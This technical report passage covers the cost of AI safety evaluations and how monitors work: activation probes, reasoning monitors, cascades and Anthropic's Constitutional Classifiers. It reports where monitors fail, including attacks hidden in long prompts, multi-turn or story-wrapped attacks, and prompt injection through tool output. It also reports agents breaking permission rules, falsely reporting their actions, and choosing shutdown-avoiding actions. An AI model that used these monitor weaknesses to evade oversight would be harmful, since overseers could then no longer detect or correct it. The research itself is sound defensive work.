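Li and colleagues tested the method on models they had left out of the calibration. The table shows the average difference between each model's estimated score and its real score on the whole benchmark. The strict version stops at a standard error of 0.1 and the loose version at 0.3.

| Benchmark | 100 random questions | ATLAS, strict | ATLAS, loose |
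|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 4.9 points | 4.8 points with 70 questions | 5.0 points with 32 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.1 points | 2.3 points with 48 questions | 2.3 points with 30 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 2.4 points | 2.0 points with 41 questions | 2.1 points with 30 |

HellaSwag has 5,600 questions, so using 41 of them is a 137-fold reduction. Most of that reduction comes from using a small sample, since 100 random questions did about as well. Choosing the questions adaptively reduces the number roughly another threefold. Ling and colleagues also note that random sampling can compete with more complex methods. On WinoGrande, the error stayed near 5 points whether the test used 32 questions or 70, which suggests that the statistical model limits accuracy there more than the number of questions does.

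The calibration also goes out of date. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark, ARC, on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the average error was about 4.4 points, compared with about 3.3 for a random split of models. A larger obstacle for safety testing is that full results from thousands of models exist only for public benchmarks. An evaluator with a secret test of weapons knowledge would first have to run many older models on the whole test. Fluid Benchmarking, a similar method, needed only 102 models for calibration, but even that many full runs might cost more than the short test would save. An adaptive test also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, so the evaluator can't run all the questions at once.

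Evaluators can also save runs by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Suppose the threshold for stronger safeguards is again solving 20% of the tasks. If a model solves 12 of the first 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 80%, and further tasks are unlikely to change the decision. But if the model's true success rate is 22%, settling the question takes about 1,600 tasks. The stopping rule has to allow for repeated checks. An evaluator who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every task, and stops the first time it clears the threshold, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Each check is another chance for the interval to clear the threshold by luck.

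### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions, allow the largest reductions in computation. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language tasks from Stanford, 100- to 200-fold and still got nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction Hugging Face found was 2- to 3.5-fold. It found no general method for benchmarks in which each test involves training a model.

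Agent benchmarks start with far fewer tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50, too few for a hundredfold cut. Agents' results also vary more from run to run, and it takes about 90 runs to measure a 60% success rate to within 10 points. The prompts and tools around the model affect the results too, so earlier agents' results are a poorer guide to which tasks are informative.

The method that achieved the 2- to 3.5-fold cut keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This works because the term p × (1 − p) in the information formula, where p is the success rate, is 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but only about 0.05 at 5% or 95%.

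Some benchmarks require evaluators to train models before testing them. The Well tests designs for scientific models on 16 datasets from fields such as fluid dynamics and astrophysics. To test one design, an evaluator trains it 80 times, for 12 hours each time on an H100 chip. Almost all the computing time goes to training, so testing each trained model on fewer examples would save very little. Dropping a dataset would save a sixteenth of the time but leave the design untested on that kind of problem.

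### Rankings and danger thresholds

The cuts reported for HELM and for agent benchmarks largely preserve the ranking of models, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know how capable one model is. For example, three models might solve 12%, 18% and 31% of a full set of hacking tasks, but 6%, 9% and 16% of a shortened set. The ranking is the same, but the best model exceeds a 20% danger threshold on the full set and falls below it on the shortened one. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between scores or reverse the order of models with similar scores.

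Compression can also remove the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would show up first. The filter for agent benchmarks drops every task that earlier agents solved less than 30% of the time, and ATLAS drops any question that no earlier model answered correctly. These tasks don't help to compare old models, and most runs on them will fail, but an evaluator should still keep them.

Short tests are more useful for tracking a model during development. The developers of Pythia, a family of small open models, saved 154 versions of each of 16 models. Hugging Face cites a warning that evaluating so many versions can cost more than the main stage of training. A developer following Hobbhahn's proposal for early testing could run a short test on every intermediate version, and the full test before release and whenever the short test's score jumps.

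### Failures too rare to observe

A short test can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million runs. Suppose an evaluator makes n independent runs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, an evaluator needs about 3 million runs without a failure. These cost $900,000 at $0.30 a run and $30,000 at $0.01 a run. That thirtyfold saving can only come from serving the target model more efficiently, because every run has to use it. Cheaper computation doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and a bound ten times tighter always takes ten times as many runs. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a billion requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day.

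Published tests are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Three million answers to the same question are no evidence about other questions. A model that can recognize a test may also behave differently outside it.

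Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than setting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 10 million runs to measure with a standard error of a tenth of its value. They reduced the number of runs by using the fact that failures tend to cluster. They generated arithmetic problems from templates with changeable names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came when a particular fraction was 2/7. A program learned which values caused errors and sampled them more often, and the researchers then corrected for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs for the same precision, but in another case the saving was less than fourfold. The method needs inputs that an evaluator can describe with a few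 variables, which is much easier for arithmetic problems than for requests from real users.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had one chance in 1,000 of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. An evaluator can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, or estimate it by sending the request many times.

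Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the worst case among many more requests than they tested. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the following relation is roughly a straight line:

ln(share of requests that score above s) = a × s + b

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, it sets the share to 1/n and solves for s.

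For example, suppose that among 1,000 test requests the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−5 and the highest is 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 5 to 3 between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, a factor of 0.6. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 1.8 for 10,000 and 1.08 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is therefore 10^−1.08, or about 8%, although no test request had more than a 0.1% chance of success.

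In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

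They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability for any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

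Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. When Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were still accurate, but each request required 100 to 500 answers. Testing 1,000 requests would therefore take at least 100,000 runs and cost at least $30,000 at $0.30 per run.

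The method assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of real ones and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

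Their analysis shows that forecasts can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of request. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to its scores on the rare ones, no forecasting method that relies on the common prompts can correct the error.

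Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model has to protect a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Only a developer can use this method, and Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

### Making rare failures common

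Evaluators with access to a model's weights can make an unsafe version of it that fails often, and then work out how often the original would fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the unsafe version by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. They sample answers from it and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

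weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the harmful answers ÷ number of runs

If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 runs to see ten failures. In the experiments, the method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

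The same experiments show how misleading it can be to test only one answer per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rephrasing one request to look innocent raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests. The forecasts were good, but the unseen set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to several hundredfold.

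Reichherzer and colleagues create the unsafe version by comparing a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then shifting them in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how fast it changes with the size of the shift, then extrapolate back to the safe model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 graded runs, plus a few thousand ungraded runs to decide how far to shift the probabilities, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

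The worst of the 41 estimates was about eight times too low. Weighting the same answers by their probabilities, as Angell and colleagues do, was sometimes far less accurate when failures took several forms. In one case, its estimate was 77 times too low because the unsafe version rarely wrote the kinds of faulty code that the safe model produced. All these tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

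Both methods need access that outside testers rarely have to a commercial model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the unsafe version. It draws answers from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. It still reads the model's internal state to identify those answers.

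There is little evidence that any of these methods works for agents. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and left longer conversations to future work. Length is a serious problem for their method because it weights each answer by the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. For long agent tasks, evaluators mostly still have to count failures directly. At $10 a run, the average in AISI's hacking tests, showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs would cost about $30,000.

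## Monitors that read the model's internal state

When a deployed model answers a user, it has already done most of the computation that a monitor needs. It has turned every token of the conversation into activations, and these often contain enough information to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. A probe reads the activations directly, so the operator doesn't have to run a second model on the same text.

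### From activations to a flag

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, and the length of the list is called the model's width. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, works in four steps:

1. While the target model runs, take the list of numbers for each token at one chosen layer, often near the middle.
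2. Multiply each number by its own weight and add up the products, which gives one score per token.
3. Combine the token scores into a single score for the whole text, for example by averaging them.
4. Convert that score into a probability and raise a flag if the probability exceeds a threshold.

Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activations, so the calculation fits on one line:

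probability of danger = σ(w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wd × hd + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here h1 to hd are the activations averaged over all tokens, d is the width, and b is a constant. To find the weights, a developer runs the target model on examples labeled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits the formula to the labels without changing the target model.

Step 2 takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 7,168 operations per token, compared with about 18 billion for the model itself. The probe therefore increases computation by one part in 2.5 million. The share is smaller for larger models, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width.

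*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with a width of 5,120. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with only 4 billion parameters, used about 760,000 times as many operations as one of the probes.

With prompt caching, the system reuses stored results for earlier text, so the target model doesn't compute those activations again. The operator has to store the probe's running total along with the key-value cache, or the probe will cover only the newest part of the conversation.

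### Finding a few dangerous tokens in a long text

Averaging a probe's scores across a text works badly when the dangerous part is short. If a probe gives dangerous tokens a score of 1 and all others 0, twenty dangerous tokens in a text of 10,000 produce an average of 0.002, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested a simple remedy at Anthropic. Their probe updates a running score after each token and keeps the highest value it reaches:

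running score = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × previous running score

Five dangerous tokens in a row bring the running score to 0.97, however long the text is. The researchers trained their probes on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. They tested the probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard, and compared the probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The averaging probe did worse than a classifier that adds 0.6% to the target model's computation. The running-score probe did better than a classifier that adds 2% but worse than one that adds 9%.

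Keeping the highest score causes the opposite problem in very long texts, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single requests. In one test, they surrounded the request with whole code repositories, so that the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

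| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running score | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

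An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average. It missed about as many attacks as Gemini did on short prompts, but it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. An operator could not have predicted that failure from the short-prompt results.

Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. At a width of 5,000 and two bytes per number, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes. The rolling probe avoids this expense because it can learn from short prompts and still find a short attack in a long one. It computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

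Probes take little compute to train, which also makes it practical to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. The best did about as well as the rolling probe.

The researchers averaged each monitor's error rates, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The rolling probe had a weighted average error rate of 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.0%, with wide margins of error. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Drawing on these findings, Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products.

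### Spending more computation on the score

A developer who wants a more accurate monitor can retrain part of the target model. Cunningham and colleagues copied the model's last layer and trained the copy as a classifier. The system adds a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. The original model processes the prompt and the question up to the last layer, and the copy completes the answer with "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still writes the reply to the user, so the retraining can't affect that reply.

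This monitor slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the target's computation, which is roughly the overhead of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead of the retrained layer at 4.25%, but only as an illustration, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. They put the overhead of a probe that uses the same added question at 3%. The difference of 1.25 points matches the computation of one layer in an 80-layer model.

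Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining only the last one. The layers below probably matter more, since they belong to the largest model. Compared with fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the final test, the partly retrained models looked worse on data like the training set, which suggests that the partly retrained models handle unfamiliar attacks better.

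Whether a retrained layer saves money depends on the price of the target model. In the chat example, the target reads 15 billion prompt tokens a day, which costs $120,000 at the flagship price of $8 per million. If price is a proxy for computation, a retrained layer that adds 4.25% costs $5,100, while the small text monitor could read the same prompts and write its verdicts for $2,300. If the target is GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million, reading the prompts costs $1,500 and the retrained layer adds only $64, but the text monitor still costs $2,300. Retrained layers and probes are therefore most useful for cheap target models. For flagships, the falling price of small models has eroded the retrained layer's advantage, though a linear probe that adds 0.1% would still cost only $120.

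Other probes spend extra computation only on hard cases. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms that combine activations: products of two, then of three, and so on up to five. If z is the list of average activations, the term of degree k is:

term k = λ1 × (u1·z)^k + λ2 × (u2·z)^k + … + λ64 × (u64·z)^k

Each u is a list of weights, u·z is a weighted sum like the one in a linear probe, and each λ is a single weight. The probe computes the linear score first. If the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1, it stops. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. The researchers train one term at a time and leave the earlier ones unchanged, so the probe gives a usable answer wherever it stops.

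On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as computing every term, while using little more compute than a linear probe. But even the full probe uses very little compute compared with the model. Its four extra terms take 256 weighted sums, so it uses about 257 times as much compute as a linear probe. With a width of 5,376, that is 2.8 million operations per prompt, while the model uses 54 billion per token. Skipping terms would matter only if the operator ran a great many such probes, or ran one on every token.

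The full probe was also only modestly more accurate than a linear one. Oldfield and colleagues compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. On four models, the full probe scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher, though the gain reached 10 points for some categories of harmful prompt.

### Running a thousand probes at once

An operator may want a separate probe for every kind of misconduct. Arithmetic is a small part of the overhead of running them, but their weights and running totals take up memory that the chip needs for key-value caches. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measures this overhead and presents probes designed to reduce it.

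GateWatch uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that translates activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. A GateWatch classifier is a logical rule about a few of these features. For example, it might flag a text if feature A or feature B appears anywhere and feature C doesn't appear at the end. The average rule uses 3.8 features, so the system needs about 14,000 multiplications per token, compared with 59 million to compute all 16,384 features at one layer. People can also read the rules, and they sometimes find that a classifier has learned a quirk of its training data.

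Spanioli and David ran 1,000 such classifiers alongside Gemma 2 9B on one Nvidia A100. The model kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput and at least 99.8% of its cache memory. With 1,000 probes of two heavier kinds, small neural networks and classifiers that use all the features, throughput fell to between 66 and 81% of normal and cache memory to about 70% when the probes read every layer and every token. Plain linear probes kept 95 to 96% of throughput when the system processed each layer's activations as they appeared instead of storing them. Most of the saving comes from processing activations this way, and the logical rules add a little more.

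Some of the 1,000 classifiers were artificial, so the experiment measured cost but not accuracy. In a separate test on 24 text-classification tasks, such as spotting spam and clickbait, GateWatch was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best conventional probes. None of the tests monitored a live agent for dangerous behavior.

### Checking every action of an agent

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and a monitor that reasons before each verdict can use more compute than the agent. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, compared such a monitor with a linear probe. They built 24 kinds of office and software tasks, each in two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy allows the agent to export certain data. The probe reads the activations after the agent has finished reasoning but before it writes the command. The reasoning monitor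 is a second model that reads the history and the agent's reasoning, about 4,000 tokens per action, and reasons about whether the action is allowed. The table gives the operations per action.

| Agent | Probe | Agent's own turn | Reasoning monitor | Monitor relative to the agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 58,000 | 1.7 trillion | 110 trillion | 64 times |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56,000 | 2.8 trillion | 110 trillion | 41 times |
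| Muse Glimmer 30B | 130,000 | 14 trillion | 110 trillion | 8 times |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 100,000 | 32 trillion | 130 trillion | 4 times |

The reasoning monitor costs nearly the same in every row, so the ratio depends mostly on the agent's cost. These figures already assume that the monitor reuses cached text. The reasoning monitor also took 33 seconds per call, while the probe check took less than a tenth of a second. If an agent must wait for approval before each action, the delay could matter more than the cost.

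The experiments also showed why a system should check every action. When the system intervened only once, just as the agent was about to break a rule, Gemma 4 still broke the rule later in 70% of the cases where the system had seemed to prevent it. Fayyazi and colleagues then had the probe check every action. After the first flag, the system adjusted the agent's activations and made it redo the turn. After any later flag, the system asked a simulated supervisor for permission. When the action was forbidden, Gemma 4's violation rate fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed almost all its permitted tasks. The violation rate for gpt-oss-20b fell only from 78% to 60%.

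The probe flagged 84 to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and wrongly flagged 7 to 14% of the critical actions that the agent was allowed to take. At a single decision, the reasoning monitor prevented about as many violations at the same false alarm rate, so the probe's advantage here is that it costs less and runs faster.

### What a reading model catches

Text monitors are usually somewhat more accurate than probes. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the best probe reached 0.982 on complete responses, while Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, reached 0.996.

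A small gap on this measure can mean many more false alarms. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe responses, the same probe flagged 19% of them in the test, while Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%. Both caught about 97 to 99% of the harmful responses. The researchers set the thresholds using only 51 safe responses, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The result also depends on the task. When the monitors scored responses as the model wrote them, a rolling probe flagged only 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones (91% against 95%) and usually flagged them later.

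In the chat example, where each alert costs $1 to review, wrongly flagging an extra 0.03% of exchanges would cancel everything a probe could save on computation.

Probes have particular trouble when the danger lies in how parts of a text relate to each other. Kramár and colleagues tested some conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The rolling probe missed 26% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model rewrote attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. The probe did better than Gemini on well-known tricks for getting past safeguards, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%. Spanioli and David found a similar pattern among probes. Their short rules beat a larger probe by 2.6 points on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in a text, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows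 from another.

Permission is another such relation, because the same command can be allowed or forbidden depending on a line in a policy. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared forbidden actions with permitted versions of the same action, the probe's AUROC was 0.916 and the reasoning monitor's was 0.949. A monitor that reads text can find the line that grants permission, but it also depends on what the agent writes. In runs where the researchers told agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning, the probe was better at predicting which agents would later falsely report what they had done, with an AUROC of 0.81 against the monitor's 0.65.

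A probe can also fail when the agent itself is deceived. Fayyazi and colleagues tested theirs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in a tool's output and sign them with the user's name. The agents took these for genuine requests, and the probe raised no alarm because it had learned to recognize the activations of an agent that knowingly breaks a rule. After the researchers refitted it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the system cut the success rate of attacks on other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma 4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss-20b. Refitting took only minutes, but the operator first has to know about the attack and collect examples of it, whereas a text monitor can be updated by adding a sentence to its instructions.

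### Where the cost advantage ends

Only someone who runs the target model can read its activations. A developer can attach probes to its own models, and anyone can attach them to an open model on rented chips. A company that buys access to a closed model sees only the text, so it needs a text monitor unless the developer offers to run probes on its behalf.

A probe also fits only one model, because its weights apply to particular numbers at a particular layer, and those numbers mean something else in a new model. GateWatch needs a new sparse autoencoder as well. Refitting a linear probe costs little in computation. If the 70,000 training prompts of Cunningham and colleagues averaged 1,000 tokens, running them through a flagship model at $8 per million tokens would cost $560. Testing the new probe takes more work, because the operator has to check again how it handles long prompts, gradual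 attacks and anything else that differs from the training examples. A text monitor can stay the same when the target model changes, although its operator should still check that it classifies the new model's behavior correctly.

Some operators might try to avoid refitting by keeping one model with a good probe and feeding it the text that other models write. Guan and colleagues did this by replaying responses from smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B. The probe itself adds almost no computation, but the replay takes about 64 billion operations per token, eight times as many as Qwen3Guard needs. Stopping at layer 48 of 64, where the probe reads, would still take six times as many. Accuracy was also less consistent than when the probe monitored its own model. Still, blocking flagged responses from a 14-billion-parameter model reduced the success rate of attacks from 50% to 4%, while refusals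 of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But an operator who has to process the text a second time can usually do it with less compute by using a small text monitor.

It is also unclear how well probes withstand attackers who know about them. Cunningham and colleagues used attacks from people who were trying to defeat other classifiers and had no access to the probes. They warn that probes could be weaker under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Kramár and colleagues found that their better designs did little to stop attacks that adapt to the monitor. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe.

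## Screening everything cheaply and escalating the suspicious cases

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe that costs almost nothing and a text monitor that is somewhat more accurate. In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor:

cost per exchange = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

The text monitor in the chat example costs $2,800 a day to run on all 10 million exchanges. If a nearly free probe screens them first and escalates 5.5%, the text monitor's cost falls to $154. The operator could also spend the savings on a better second-stage monitor. GPT-6 Sol would cost $60,000 a day on all the traffic but $3,300 on the escalated 5.5%, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna would cost on all the traffic.

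The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. Longer texts give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, so escalated exchanges may be longer than average and the actual cost higher.

The first stage can be simpler than a probe. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, put fixed text-matching rules in front of a model that costs $0.0003 per step. The rules handled 74.2% of the steps without the model, so the cost of running the model fell by the same percentage. When the rate of misbehavior rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. An operator could therefore set a budget for this cascade without knowing how much misbehavior to expect.

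If the first stage is itself a language model, its cost limits the saving. For example, if it costs a third as much per case as the second stage and escalates 10% of cases, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. Even with no escalations, it would cost 33% as much.

### What the first stage misses

The expensive monitor never sees an exchange that the cheap one lets through, so the losses multiply:

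share of harmful exchanges caught = share that the first stage escalates × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%.

The operator can reduce misses by escalating a wider range of scores, but this takes more compute. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) analyses a cascade whose first stage escalates every case that scores within a set margin of its threshold. The right margin depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates only scores between 0.10 and 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes up most of the running time.

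Whether the savings justify the misses depends on the price of the second stage. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, and the probe lets through 10 that the text monitor would have caught. The cascade saves $2,646 a day, or about $265 for each missed exchange. An operator who values catching one at more than $265 should run the text monitor on everything. With GPT-6 Sol as the second stage, the cascade is easier to justify because it saves $5,670 for each missed exchange. When the second stage gets cheaper, the operator should escalate more. If its price fell tenfold, the same $154 a day would cover 55% of the traffic.

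The misses are also hard to count. The operator could run the text monitor on a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe let through, which would cost about $26 a day. But with only 10 harmful exchanges among 9.45 million, this check would find one about every ten days. To measure the miss rate, the operator has to run the probe on a collection of known harmful examples, and the accuracy of the result will depend on the quality of that collection.

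### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the costs of several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, language models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past it, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

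The improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another scored the reply token by token and could stop it midway. In automated tests, the system blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated this by applying token costs to a sample of real queries and assuming efficient caching.

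*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three further designs. Testers had found that judging the prompt and the reply separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the replies as well, where a smaller model had read them before.

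Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade in which a small model screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a newer Haiku model that cost roughly three times as much to run. These proportions match the example above, where the formula puts the first stage at 77% of the total cost, which is also the share they report. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. More efficient software and the newer Haiku model account for a threefold saving, so screening contributed only about a factor of two.

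To save more compute, the researchers needed a first stage that used almost none. Cunningham and colleagues had already found in their 2025 study that a probe works well as a first stage. The final system screens everything with a linear probe that reads all the layers of the guarded model. It escalates 5.5% of the traffic to Haiku 4.5 and bases the verdict on a weighted average of the two scores. By the formula, this takes 5.5% of the compute needed to run Haiku on everything, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving the researchers report.

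The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five test questions.

| Design | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
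| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

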